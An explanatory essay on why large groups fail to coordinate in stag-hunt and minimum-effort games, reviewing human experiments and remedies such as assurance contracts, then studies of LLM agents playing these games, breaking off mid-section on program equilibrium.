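A leader might do better than a show of numbers, because everyone hears the same proposal from the same person. Roberto Weber, Colin Camerer, Yuval Rottenstreich and Marc Knez tested this in *The Illusion of Leadership* (2001). Small and large groups played a minimum-effort game for a couple of rounds. Then a randomly chosen participant stood up and urged the others to choose the efficient action. The experimenters had suggested what to say.

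Weber (2015) reports in *The Economics of Effective Leadership* that effort rose after the leader's speech in both small and large groups. It stayed high in the small groups but fell again in the large ones. Participants blamed the leaders for this effect of group size. Just after the speeches, they rated the two sets of leaders equally good, but by the end they rated the leaders of small groups almost 1.5 points higher on a nine-point scale. In a second experiment, members of large groups voted more often to replace their leader, although doing so cost them a little money.

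The speech was public, so the failure wasn't due to people missing the message. In a large group, nearly every listener must act on the message and expect the others to do the same. Dong, Montero and Possajennikov asked followers in advance how they would respond to each possible action by a leader, and traced persistent failure to followers who did not follow the leader. Leaders can succeed when they have fewer people to persuade. In experiments by Jordi Brandts and David Cooper that Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit describe, managers had to rescue a failing firm of four workers. Talking to the workers helped more than paying them bonuses.

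Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit had an experimenter tell all the players to choose the highest number. The experimenter had nothing to gain from their choices, which removes Aumann's worry about the speaker's motives. The instruction worked in groups that stayed together, but only if someone read it aloud, and it failed in groups whose members changed from round to round. People who expect to meet again have a reason to sustain a good start, and the experimenter's authority was not enough without that reason.

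A leader who always gives the same advice also gives listeners little information. Cooper, Hamman and Weber found that leaders built credibility by sometimes not advising people to invest, even when that advice might have been profitable. Listeners then followed their later recommendations more often. This is close to Aumann's point, since a recommendation is more informative when the leader might have withheld it.

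A leader can also act instead of talking. Weber describes an experiment by Jan Potters, Martin Sefton and Lise Vesterlund in which one person, the boss, knew how much a joint effort was worth and chose first whether to work. Workers who didn't know the value joined a working boss 81% of the time, compared with only a third of the time when they knew it. A boss would lose by working when the effort was worth little, so workers who didn't know the value could trust the boss's decision to work as a sign that it was higher, in a way they could not have trusted words alone.

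### A step that an exploiter would not take

A player can use the same logic to show what it wants. The political scientist Andrew Kydd modeled this in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). In his model, two states each know their own preferences but not the other's. A state may prefer either to cooperate with a cooperator or to exploit it. A state that wants cooperation can prove it by taking a step that an exploiter would find too risky to imitate, but the step must not be so risky that states that want cooperation avoid it too.

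Kydd applied the model to the end of the Cold War. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union gave up more missiles than the United States did, and a year later Mikhail Gorbachev announced that it would cut its forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. A state planning to attack Western Europe would have been reluctant to make such cuts. However, the Soviet economy was in trouble, and a government that needs to save money may cut its army whatever its intentions. The less an aggressive government would have lost by making the cuts, the weaker they were as evidence of peaceful intentions.

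Bob cannot prove he is honest in the hunt just by throwing money away. Suppose Ann will join only if Bob first makes some sacrifice. If he wants the joint hunt, her trust is worth 7 to him, because he gets 10 instead of 3. If he is an exploiter who gets 12 for abandoning her, it is worth 9. An exploiter would therefore give up more for her trust than an honest hunter would, so a sacrifice can show that Bob is honest only if it is a greater loss to an exploiter than to an honest hunter.

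A trial hunt does this. Suppose Ann and Bob are both sincere, but each thinks there is only a 20% chance that the other is. That is below the 30% they need, so they would both hunt hares. Suppose they first hold a smaller hunt, with every payoff scaled down by the same proportion, and go on to the main hunt only if both turn up. Sincere hunters will turn up and exploiters will stay away only if those choices give each of them the highest payoff. The next table shows what each kind of hunter loses in the trial by turning up, and what he gains later, if the trial has the same stakes as the main hunt.

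| | Average cost of turning up at the trial | Average gain in the main hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere hunter | 3 − 2 = 1.0 | 20% × (10 − 3) = 1.4 |
| Exploiter | 4.8 − 2 = 2.8 | 20% × (12 − 3) = 1.8 |

A sincere hunter who turns up gives up a certain hare, worth 3, for a 20% chance of 10. An exploiter who turns up to win the other hunter's trust, planning to exploit him in the main hunt, gives up more. By staying away, he would get 12 if the other turned up and 3 otherwise, which averages 4.8.

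An exploiter must therefore lose at least 1.8 by turning up to the trial, and a sincere hunter no more than 1.4. The stakes must be at least 64% of the main hunt's, because exploiters would turn up too if they were smaller. Sincere hunters will accept stakes of up to 140%. At 80%, a sincere hunter loses 0.8 by turning up and an exploiter would lose 2.24, so only sincere hunters turn up.

When the hunters trust each other less, the trial has to be smaller, and a narrower range of sizes will work. If each thinks there is only a 10% chance that the other is sincere, the stakes must be between 31% and 35% of the main hunt's. If that chance is below about 7%, no size works with these payoffs, because any trial big enough to deter exploiters is too risky for a sincere hunter.

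### What a credible message leaves unsolved

A message about what someone will do is most credible when the speaker would want to follow through if believed, and would not have sent it if he planned to do something else. Talk alone can meet both conditions when people's interests are compatible. When someone planning to exploit the others would say the same thing, the speaker has to give something up to show that he means it. Either way, the evidence is only about the speaker, and cooperation in a large group depends on many other people.

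Suppose ten hunters all need one another, and each thinks there is an 80% chance that any other hunter wants the joint hunt. The chance that all nine others want it is then 13%, which is too low for a hunter to join even if everyone who wants the hunt is certain to turn up. If one hunter proves that he wants it, the other nine are each still unsure about eight companions. At least five of the ten must prove it before every hunter sees a better than 30% chance that the whole party wants the hunt. This assumes that the rest have not yet had an opportunity to prove themselves, so their silence is not evidence either way.

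Even if all ten hunters prove that they want the joint hunt, each must still be 87% sure that every other hunter will turn up. Van Huyck's groups fell to the lowest effort although everyone could see from the payoffs that nobody would gain by exploiting the others. Costly reassurance can show a group that it is in an assurance game, and its members can then suggest which equilibrium to aim for. But when success needs everyone, a little doubt about whether each person will follow through is enough to keep the others at home.

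## Which arrangements let large groups succeed?

Talk and leadership are meant to create trust by changing what people expect, but they do little for a group that has already failed to coordinate. In Dong, Montero and Possajennikov's *Communication, Leadership and Coordination Failure* (2015), neither a leader's suggestion nor example raised groups above the lowest effort for long. Other arrangements give people better reasons for confidence, change who takes part, or change what each person stands to lose.

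### Starting small and growing

Since pairs usually do well in the minimum-effort game, Weber tried to build successful groups of 12 from them. Each session had 12 students, but at first only two played. The rest joined later, nearly always one at a time, on a schedule everybody had seen in advance. In nine sessions, the waiting students sat in the room and saw the group's lowest number after every round, and the players knew this. In three others, they waited elsewhere and joined without knowing what had happened.

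All five comparison groups that started with 12 members fell to 1, the lowest level. Of the nine groups whose newcomers knew the history, five kept their lowest number at 3 or more for at least two rounds after reaching 12 members, and three of those five were at 7, the highest level. The other four ended at 1, but none reached it until they had grown past nine members. The three groups with uninformed newcomers were all at 1 by the time they had eight members.

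Growing a group one member at a time helps because players come to trust those they have already succeeded with. In this game, a player needs to be at least 50% sure that everyone else will cooperate. If 12 people play together for the first time, each must be 94% sure of every other player. But if a player has already succeeded with ten of the others and is now 99% sure of each, the chance that all ten will cooperate is 90%, so he needs to be only about 55% sure of the newcomer. The newcomer hasn't played with any of them, but he has watched them succeed, which gives him a reason to trust them.

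This also explains why the history matters so much. Existing members had good reason to worry about the newcomers in the three sessions without it, because at least six of the ten newcomers in each session chose a number below 7 the first time they played.

The evidence for growth is encouraging but not strong. If we count each group as a single observation, the difference between the grown groups and those that started large is only marginally significant (p just under 0.1 in a one-tailed test). Growth can also lead members to expect worse coordination. In one session, the lowest number fell by one when the group grew, and members came to anticipate this and lowered their choices. In a related experiment, Weber let four people manage the growth. All four added members too quickly, and the lowest number dropped. Two of them started again more slowly, and their groups reached 12 members with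 lowest numbers of 6 and 7.

As Weber points out, none of this helps a group that is already large and stuck.

### Choosing partners

A large group may solve its coordination problem if its members can choose whom to work with. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, tested this in groups of 8 and 24. In each of 30 rounds, everyone chose an effort from 1 to 7 and named the people they wanted as partners. Two people worked together only if each had named the other. A player's pay depended on the lowest effort among their partners and was proportional to the number of partners, so someone who worked with half of the others earned half the amount in the usual payoff table.

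| | Fixed partners | Chosen partners |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of 8 that reached the highest effort | 3 of 8 | 9 of 10 |
| Groups of 24 that reached the highest effort | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

In the third group of 24 whose members chose their partners, one person repeatedly lowered his effort, and some of the others stopped working with him. By the end, nearly everyone in these groups was working with nearly everyone else, so they were as large in practice as the groups that failed.

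Standard theory didn't predict this. When people can choose partners, there are far more equilibria, and the researchers' evolutionary model still favours the one in which everybody works together at the lowest effort. But the payoffs may explain why it worked. A player at 7 with fixed partners does better to drop to 1 if anyone else does, whereas a player who can choose partners can stay at 7 and avoid the low performers. In a group of 24, staying at 7 earns more than dropping to 1 and getting 70 points with everyone, as long as 13 of the 23 others are also at 7, because 13/23 of the full 130 points is about 73. Partner choice therefore makes it worthwhile to stay at 7 when a little over half of the others do, rather than only when all of them do. In the first round, 65% of the people in these groups chose 7.

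Players did use this power. In the groups of eight, they dropped fewer than 1% of partners who had worked at least as hard as they had, but 39% of those who had worked less and were also their weakest partners. About seven in ten of the weakest partners who were dropped then raised their effort. Dropping someone cost the player money in the short run in about half of all cases, so some players seem to have accepted a loss to get better behaviour later. The published version, *Efficient coordination in weakest link games* (2016), adds that partner choice helps even when excluded people suffer no material loss, so punishment can't be the only reason it works.

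Everyone in this experiment could look up what every other member had done in every earlier round, which is rarely possible in a group of thousands. Partner choice also works only when a smaller group can get the benefit without the cooperation of the people it excludes. Neighbours who want to keep a lake clean can refuse to deal with a polluter, but he can still pollute the lake.

### Raising the stakes in steps

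A group can also start at full size with little at risk, rather than adding people gradually. In *One Step at a Time*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020) had groups of four in Beijing play a stag hunt for 12 rounds. Each round, players chose whether to give a set number of points, called the stake. If all four gave, each got back twice the stake. Otherwise, those who had given lost their stake. Players could not talk, and after each round they learned only whether all four had given.

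All groups faced the same high stake, usually 14 points, in the last six rounds. They differed in how they got there.

| First six rounds | Gave in the first round | Groups that succeeded in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| High stake throughout | About 60% | 17% |
| Stake of 2, then a jump | More than 90% | 33% |
| Stake rising from 2 to 12 in steps of 2 | More than 90% | 61% |

A player who cares only about his average earnings would need to be at least 50% confident in the others whether the stake was 2 or 14, because he always risks as much as he hopes to gain. But people are more willing to risk 2 points than 14, and they seem to know this about one another. Each success then makes the next step look safe. Groups on the gradual path that succeeded in one round succeeded in the next more than 90% of the time.

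The jump from 2 to 14 caused many groups that had been doing well to fail. Only about 15% fewer of their members gave, but the success rate fell by around 40 percentage points because one defector is enough to make a group fail.

When the researchers reshuffled people into new groups, those who had been through the gradual rounds were more likely to give at first (86% against 74%). They found their new partners less reliable, and the difference disappeared after one round, so the trust they had built was mostly in particular people.

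Nobody has shown that small stakes are enough for a large group to succeed. If each person gives with probability 0.9, all four members of a small group will give 66% of the time, close to the result in Beijing, but all 20 members of a larger group will give only 12% of the time. Most groups of 20 would fail on the first and easiest step, and groups in the Beijing experiment that failed once rarely recovered. A large group might do better to combine small stakes with slow growth.

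### Rewards, fines and rivals

If people won't take the risk at the current payoffs, changing the payoffs may help. Brandts and Cooper (2006), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, let groups of four workers fall into low effort and then raised the bonus for working hard together. Effort rose, but large bonus increases did no more than small ones. Once a group had settled on higher effort, cutting the bonus made little difference. These results are puzzling if people respond to the size of the reward. The researchers suggest that the increase served as a signal (quoted in Organizations and Markets, *Coordination (Games) in Organizations*, 2006). Nearly everyone responded to it by working somewhat harder, and if enough people raised their effort a lot, the rest followed.

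A temporary reward may not work as well in a large group, since Van Huyck's groups of 14 to 16 stayed at 7 only while high numbers cost nothing. The two experiments differ in more than group size, though, and removing a cost and then restoring it all at once may be a poor way to build confidence. Even so, doubling the value of the stag to 20 in a party of a hundred lowers the confidence a hunter needs in each companion only from 98.8% to 98.1%, so a larger reward may do little to help.

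Fines make playing safe less attractive. In the running example, a fine of more than 3 on anyone who hunted hare would make joining the better choice whatever the others did. The difficulty is finding someone to impose it. *Punishment Fosters Efficiency in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game* (Le Lec, Matthey and Rydval, 2012) reports an experiment in which players could fine one another. Groups of eight played eight ordinary rounds, and most ended up at low effort. For the next eight rounds, members of some groups could pay 10 cents to take 20 cents from another member. Members of other groups could only send points that expressed disapproval, at no cost to anyone.

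| | Groups | Average lowest effort at the end | Groups whose lowest effort rose from round 8 to round 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 8 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Disapproval | 12 | 2.6 | 2 |
| Fines | 12 | 3.7 | 8 |

Disapproval raised people's hopes for a few rounds, but most groups then fell back to lower effort. The improvement from fines lasted longer, and players didn't need to impose many to get it. However, of the six groups that had sunk to the lowest effort before fines were introduced, four returned to it.

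Members of a larger group can each pay less to punish someone. In the experiment, a person who chose 1 earned 1.40 euros, and seven others could cancel those earnings by paying 10 cents each. But each of the seven would rather let the other six pay, and that temptation also grows with the group. The experiment hid people's identities from round to round, so those who were fined couldn't take revenge on their punishers, as they often could in a real village.

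Competition with another group is a less direct way of changing the payoffs. In *The effect of intergroup competition on group coordination*, Bornstein, Gneezy and Nagel (2002) put pairs of seven-person groups against each other in the minimum-effort game. The group whose lowest number was higher earned its usual pay, and the other group earned nothing. In the tenth and last round, the lowest number averaged 4.1 in competing groups and about 2.2 in groups that weren't competing. Telling people how another group had done, without making the groups compete, had no such effect.

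Winner-takes-all competition works partly by removing the safe action. A player who chooses 1 can normally count on 70 pesetas, but under this competition he gets 35 if the groups tie and nothing if his group loses. After a loss, which earns him nothing, he can also try a higher number without expecting to do worse. The losing group's lowest number rose after about half of all losses. Improving coordination this way is expensive, because if both groups reach 7, they split the prize and each player gets 65 pesetas, less than the 70 he would have had if everyone had chosen 1 with no competition.

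A milder version of the competition avoids this problem. When both groups kept their usual pay and the winners got a bonus of 100 pesetas, average effort in the last round was 4.0, compared with 2.4 in groups that only saw each other's results. So competition can help even when the safe action is still available, though the statistical evidence for this version is weaker.

### Seeing what the others do

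Hunters would find it easier to trust each other if they could see one another at their posts, but seeing what the others did last time is not enough. In the ordinary rounds of the punishment experiment, everyone saw each member's effort after every round, and effort still fell in most groups. The groups of 24 with fixed partners could look up the whole history of play and never got above the lowest level.

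Letting people see each other's choices as they make them is more promising in theory. Suppose a hundred hunters take their posts one by one, in full view, and the hunt needs all of them. The last hunter needs no trust, because he can see the other 99. The ninetieth depends on only ten more people, so he must be 89% sure of each. The first must still be 98.8% sure of each of the 99 who follow, but he can expect their doubts to shrink as the line fills. Dong and her co-authors mention a 2004 experiment by Weber and others in which players moved in turn and were more likely to coordinate on high effort.

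Live observation also lets people limit their losses. If a hunter who sees someone leave still has time to catch a smaller hare, worth 2, the probability he needs to assign to everyone else staying falls from 0.30 to 0.125. In a party of ten, he then needs to be 79% sure of each companion instead of 87%.

The closest experimental test so far was in Düsseldorf, where the larger groups failed even though players could change their choice at any moment. But they were playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a defector profited until the others reacted. In an assurance game, a player would gain nothing by defecting while the others cooperated, so the same freedom to react might work better, but nobody has tested this in larger groups.

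### Pledges that take effect together

All of these remedies leave some risk for a hunter who joins too early, but a conditional commitment can remove it. In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, the economist Alexander Tabarrok (1998) explains the idea with a town that needs a dike before a flood. If too few people help, their work is wasted, so the mayor asks volunteers to come to the town hall and promises that work will start only if enough of them turn up. This is an assurance contract, in which a pledge binds only once a threshold is met.

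Suppose ten hunters can catch a stag only if all of them take part, and they can sign an enforceable pledge to hunt it. The pledge binds them only if all ten sign, so if anyone refuses, the others are free to hunt hares.

| | All the others sign | Someone else refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Signs the pledge | 10 | 3 |
| Signs a pledge with a bonus of 1 for failure | 10 | 4 |
| Refuses | 3 | 3 |

The pledge raises the payoff for joining a failed hunt from 0 to 3, which is what a hunter gets by refusing, so signing can't hurt him. The minimum chance of success he must expect before joining falls from 0.3 to zero.

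But signing doesn't help him either if someone else refuses. Nobody signing is therefore still an equilibrium, and even a trivial inconvenience makes it a stable one. Suppose the walk to the village hall lowers his payoff by 0.1 and a successful hunt raises it by 7. Signing is then worthwhile if the chance that all the others sign is at least 1.4%. To reach that chance, he must be 62% sure of each of the others in a party of ten, and 96% sure of each in a party of a hundred.

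Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract deals with this by paying people who sign if the threshold is missed. In the table, the organiser pays each signer 1 if somebody refuses. With the walk deducted, a signer gets 3.9 if the pledge fails and 9.9 if it succeeds. Both are better than 3, so he should sign whatever he expects the others to do. Since this is true of everyone, all ten sign and the organiser pays nothing. The organiser can charge a fee when the hunt succeeds, if it is less than what each hunter gains.

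Organisers have to budget for failure, because they end up paying the bonuses about a third of the time, according to notes on a talk in the Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*. The laboratory results are still good. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, in *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding*, found that offering the bonus only to early contributors worked as well as offering it to everyone. According to the working paper, bonuses can raise the rate of successful campaigns by 50% or more and can pay for themselves. In a newer experiment, which Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) summarises, a buyer needed several owners to sell, and an owner could earn more by holding out. By the second half of the sessions, the bonus had nearly doubled how often enough owners agreed. Tabarrok helped run the crowdfunding tests of his own invention, so more tests by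 people with less of a stake in it would be useful.

The organiser also has to choose the threshold well. If the hunt can succeed with seven of the ten hunters and each signs with probability 0.9, a threshold of seven is met 99% of the time and a threshold of ten only 35%. But if the hunt needs eight, a threshold of seven can commit seven people to a hunt that will fail.

Free riding makes it harder to choose how many people must sign. A dike protects people who didn't help to build it, so if 70 of 100 villagers are enough, everyone would rather be one of the other 30. Requiring all 100 removes that temptation, because each signature is then essential, but it lets anyone who doesn't care about floods block the dike. In Tabarrok's model, an organiser who doesn't know how much each person values the dike can't always avoid failure. In one example with a large population, the most profitable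 contract succeeds only half the time, even though building costs nothing.

Finally, people have to do what they signed up to do. Crowdfunding makes this easy, since a contributor hands over the money and gets it back if the campaign fails. A hunter's signature is only a promise to turn up tomorrow, and if nobody enforces it, the hunters face the original game again. A fine of more than 3 for staying away would solve this, but the enforcer would need to know who had stayed away, and the hunters would need to trust the enforcer.

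### How the remedies compare

For a hundred hunters who each have a 90% chance of joining, doubling the reward or letting people retreat early would make almost no difference, because each hunter would still need to be about 98% sure that each of the others would join. A very large group needs an arrangement that lets it succeed without some of its members, as partner choice can, or one that makes joining worthwhile whatever the others do, as enforced fines or failure bonuses can.

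| Remedy | Changes | Needs | Tested on | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow growth | Membership and beliefs | A successful small group; newcomers who know its history | Groups grown from 2 to 12 | The group grows too fast, or comes to expect a drop with each newcomer |
| Partner choice | Membership and payoffs | A record of what each person did; a benefit that outsiders can't spoil | Groups of 8 and 24 | The effort needs the people it excludes |
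| Rising stakes | Beliefs | A task that comes in small versions; stable membership | Groups of 4 | An early failure, a sudden jump or new partners |
| Higher rewards | Payoffs and beliefs | Someone to pay | Groups of 4 | The gain is too small to offset doubts about many people |
| Fines | Payoffs | People willing to punish; visible effort | Groups of 8 | Everyone leaves the punishing to others |
| Competition | Payoffs | A comparable rival | Pairs of 7-person groups | Losers get nothing, or the prize is too small |
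| Live observation | Beliefs, and payoffs if people can retreat | Visible choices and time to react | Groups of up to 9, with a temptation to defect | Early movers still depend on everyone who follows |
| Assurance contract | Payoffs | The right threshold; an enforcer who can see who performs | Laboratory crowdfunding | Nobody signs, or signers don't perform |
| Contract with failure bonus | Payoffs | The same, plus money for bonuses | Laboratory crowdfunding and sales by several owners | The organiser misjudges the threshold or can't pay |

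## Do AI agents coordinate in these games?

Researchers have begun to run these games with AI agents in place of people. Each agent is a large language model that receives the rules and the results of earlier rounds as text and replies with an action. Results range from total failure to near-perfect success, depending on the model, the wording of the instructions and whether the agents can exchange messages. AI agents also differ from people in ways that matter for large groups, since many can be copies of one model and some can read each other's code.

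### Silence and a single word

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the running example. Four agents played for three rounds with the same payoffs as in that example (10, 0 and 3), and the hunt succeeded only if all four joined. The models were Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, all from 2024. In some games, each agent could broadcast one word before choosing. The table shows how often agents cooperated.

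| | No messages | One word each |
|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 0% | 96.7% |
| Two pairs from the same model families | 52.2% | 100% |

The four different models never hunted the stag in silence. When they could send one word, they quickly settled on "stag", which made up 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds. The paired groups did better in silence, but agents that joined failed hunts got nothing, and the average score was 17.9 out of a possible 30. The paper calls this part a pilot study and doesn't give the number of games, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the size of the increase in cooperation.

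Aumann's objection, that a speaker may gain by misleading the listener, doesn't apply to these payoffs. Messages worked less well when an agent could gain by holding back while the others cooperated. In a second game, four agents could put tokens into a shared pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among them, so each token returned 0.4 to the agent that gave it. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71%, but average earnings fell by almost a third because agents could pay to punish one another, and those that signalled cooperation became targets. When the multiplier was 4, each token returned 1 to its giver, so an agent gained nothing by holding back. Messages then raised contributions from 55% to 100%.

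GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o1-preview went from 0% to 100% in that last version. Madmoun and Lahlou present this as evidence that their findings extend to stronger models, but they did not run the stag hunt with those models, so the result supports that claim only for the shared pot.

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) repeated the hunt with the same payoffs and the same four models, in 20 games of five rounds. With honest messages, agents chose the stag 89% of the time, but the hunt succeeded in only 77% of rounds because all four agents had to choose the stag for it to succeed.

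They then limited whose words each agent could read. In the ring, an agent saw only its two neighbours' words. In the star, one agent saw everyone's words and the others saw only that agent's word. They told only some groups about these limits. The table gives the share of rounds in which the hunt succeeded.

| Words each agent could read | Told about the limits | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
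| Two neighbours' (ring) | 5% | 100% |
| The central agent's (star) | 0% | 80% |

El Mir and colleagues conclude that the missing words did little harm and that agents failed because they reasoned about what they could not see. This resembles the mail game, where doubt about an unseen confirmation keeps both hunters at home. But the two versions of the instructions differed in more than whether they mentioned the limits. Agents that knew about the limits were also told to consider what unseen players might have said and whether it was safe to cooperate, which was likely to raise doubt. The other version left out the number of players and hid the past actions of anyone whose words an agent couldn't read. Even when every word was visible, success differed by 30 percentage points between the two versions, so the wording must explain part of the gap.

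### Groups of copies

Two experiments used larger groups in which every agent was a copy of the same model. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, play a hunt for 20 rounds. The stag paid each agent 20 if all ten joined and the hare paid 12, so the required belief was 0.6. To reach that, an agent that treated the others' choices as independent would have to be 94% sure that any given one would join. The agents could not send messages, but after each round they learned whether the hunt had succeeded and how many had chosen hare.

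The experimenters varied how many of the others' past actions each agent could see, from none to all, with 12 runs at each level. Total earnings, which counted early rounds slightly more than later ones, were 2,082 when agents saw none of these actions and 2,408 when they saw all of them, but there was no statistically significant trend across the levels. Changing which agents could observe which others also made no significant difference.

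Ilami and Heydari describe the group as near-optimal even with no information about individual agents. That seems generous, because the group's score of 2,082 is only a little over halfway between what ten agents would have earned by always hunting hare (about 1,540) and by always catching the stag (about 2,566). The score implies that the hunt succeeded in 53% to 80% of rounds, compared with 85% to 93% with full information.

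This is still far better than people did in the minimum-effort game, where every group of eight or more fell to the lowest effort level. The researchers required every agent to join the hunt because the model coordinated too easily when fewer were needed. However, they told every agent in the instructions that the group earns far more by coordinating on the stag. Van Huyck's participants had no such hint, and human groups did much better when someone read out advice to choose a high level.

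The second experiment used the minimum-effort game itself. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 models with downloadable weights and 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. In the standard setup, ten copies of a model chose efforts from 0 to 10 for five rounds, and each copy's payoff was twice the group's lowest effort minus its own effort. Each model played 50 times. In 64% of cases, effort was within 20% of the best equilibrium.

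Success may have been less common than that figure suggests, because the figure is based on average effort, while payoffs depend on the lowest effort. If nine agents choose 10 and one chooses 0, the average is 9, close to the best equilibrium, but each of the nine loses 10. Some of the small models may also simply tend to pick large numbers. Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 1B chose efforts of 9.9 or more, but they also took nearly the maximum from a shared pool in another game, where choosing a large number was selfish. Larger models such as Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4 chose less extreme numbers in both games.

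Kumar and colleagues also tested whether play in such games predicts how well models do useful work. In more than 17,000 runs, they organised the same models into teams that shared a budget, analysed a dataset and wrote a scientific report. Models that chose higher effort in the minimum-effort game wrote slightly more accurate reports. After adjusting for the model's size and general ability, accuracy was 0.019 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, for each standard deviation of effort. But the reports were also lower in quality (by 0.039) and less complete (by 0.096, though this result did not hold under a different statistical method). The game is therefore at best a weak guide to which models will work well in a team.

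### Newer models in pairs

Most of what we know about more recent models comes from two-player games. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 317 stag-hunt stories based on a catalogue of AI risks. The payoffs differed between stories, and the main test described them in words instead of numbers. Each of 15 models played both sides of every story, and the two sides could not exchange messages. The score is the share of stories in which both players joined, which is the best outcome for the two together.

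| Model | Best joint outcome |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% |
| Qwen3 8B | 85% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% |

The average over all 15 models was 57%. More capable models did not generally do better, and some of the strongest did worse than a model with 3 billion parameters. The small model may have picked whichever option sounded cooperative, while a stronger model weighed what it would lose if the other side stayed out. A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean better strategy, because the safe action can be the right choice against an unknown partner. In one published story, for example, the model is a defence minister facing a rival state, and nothing in such a story suggests that the other side is a copy of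 the same model.

Average scores across all the types of game in the benchmark were 6 percentage points lower when two different models played each other. In a separate test with six models, a trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised the average score across all the games by 31 points.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is another large comparison, covering 25 models from seven developers, 38 games and almost 52,000 trials. In coordination games, models coordinated between 62% and 85% of the time. In prisoner's dilemmas, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5% (Claude Opus 4.6). The coordination figures are averages over a category of games, so they are weak evidence of how a model handles the particular risk in a stag hunt.

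A model's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma may not predict how it will act in a stag hunt. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash cooperated at almost the same rate in Affonso's prisoner's dilemmas (56.2% and 56.8%), but they scored 31% and 85% in the stag hunt stories of Cobben and colleagues. The two studies used different instructions, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the distinction between wanting to exploit a partner and doubting that the partner will cooperate.

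Results can also change quickly between versions. Affonso found that cooperation in OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive releases, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. None of these experiments includes the strongest models of late 2026, and the older results are a poor guide to how those models would play.

### Is there a size effect?

People usually find the minimum-effort game much harder in larger groups. Nobody has yet published an estimate of how group size alone affects AI agents' success in an assurance game.

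Kumar and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of group size. They ran the minimum-effort game with 6, 10, 16 and 20 copies of a model under the same payoff rule. But they report only one estimate of that effect, pooled across six different games. It was practically zero, so size may not have mattered in any game, or it may have mattered in one and been diluted by the others. Their groups also contained only copies of the same model, and there is reason to expect size to matter less among copies.

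El Mir and colleagues tried groups of two to six agents, but they added a different model at each step, and every group failed because one member always sabotaged the hunt. Ilami and Heydari always used ten agents. A proper test of group size would keep the models, instructions and payoffs fixed, add agents, and report how often the whole group succeeded. It should report results separately for groups of copies of one model and for mixed groups, because theory predicts very different results for the two.

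### When the players are copies

Earlier, we saw that a larger group doesn't make coordination harder if everyone's choice has the same cause. Copies of one model come closer to meeting that condition than people do, but how close depends on why an agent might fail to join.

Suppose we are 90% sure that a certain model always joins, and think that otherwise it never does. The chance that all its copies join is then 90%, whether there are ten or a hundred. Now suppose we know that the model joins nine times out of ten, because its replies are partly random. If each copy's reply varies independently, ten copies all join only 35% of the time, and a hundred almost never do, even though they share the same strong tendency to join.

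Current models sometimes make different choices when given the same story. When Cobben and colleagues ran 13 of their models five times on a sample of stories from all their games, a model's reply matched its most common choice 92% of the time. If every copy departed from its usual choice independently 8% of the time, ten copies that usually join would all do so only 43% of the time. The real figure may be higher, since the departures could be concentrated in stories where the model is nearly undecided. Developers can also reduce the randomness, as El Mir and colleagues did by using the setting that nearly always picks the most likely reply. Even then, copies can choose differently if they have different roles, instructions or histories.

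An agent that knows it is playing with exact copies of itself in the same situation might take its own choice as a sign of what the others will choose. It would then compare 10 for joint hunting with 3 for playing safe, and join. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because the agent's choice doesn't cause the others'. Without this reasoning, knowing that the others are copies only rules out outcomes in which some join and others play safe. The agent can expect the others to share its inclination, whether that is to join or to play safe, so both equilibria remain.

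Acting alike also helps when the group fails to catch the stag, because everyone still gets hares. Suppose ten agents each have a 50% chance of joining the hunt. If they all act alike, they catch the stag half the time and hares otherwise, for an average payoff of 6.5 each. If they act independently, the hunt almost always fails and those who joined get nothing, so the average is about 1.5.

Acting alike becomes a disadvantage if the hunt can succeed without everyone. Suppose the hunt needs 70 of a hundred agents, and each joins with probability 0.8. If they choose independently, the hunt almost always succeeds. If they are copies that all act alike, it fails one time in five, because any reason for one to stay away applies to all of them.

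Shared text can produce the same kind of failure even among different models. Madmoun and Lahlou had four agents play a series of short games, beginning with prisoner's dilemmas. After each game, another model wrote a strategic lesson that was added to every agent's instructions. In the final game, a repeated public goods game with punishment, these agents earned 27% less than agents with no earlier experience. Agents that played the same series but received only generic advice as lessons earned more than either group. The pessimistic lessons suited the earlier games, but all four agents carried them into the final game, where cooperation could increase their earnings.

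### Agents that can read each other's code

Software agents, unlike people, can show one another the instructions that will determine their choices. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz used this idea to define a program equilibrium. Each player submits a program that can read all the others, and the programs then choose the actions. The programs are in equilibrium if no player would gain by submitting a different one.

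In the running example, each hunter could submit this program:

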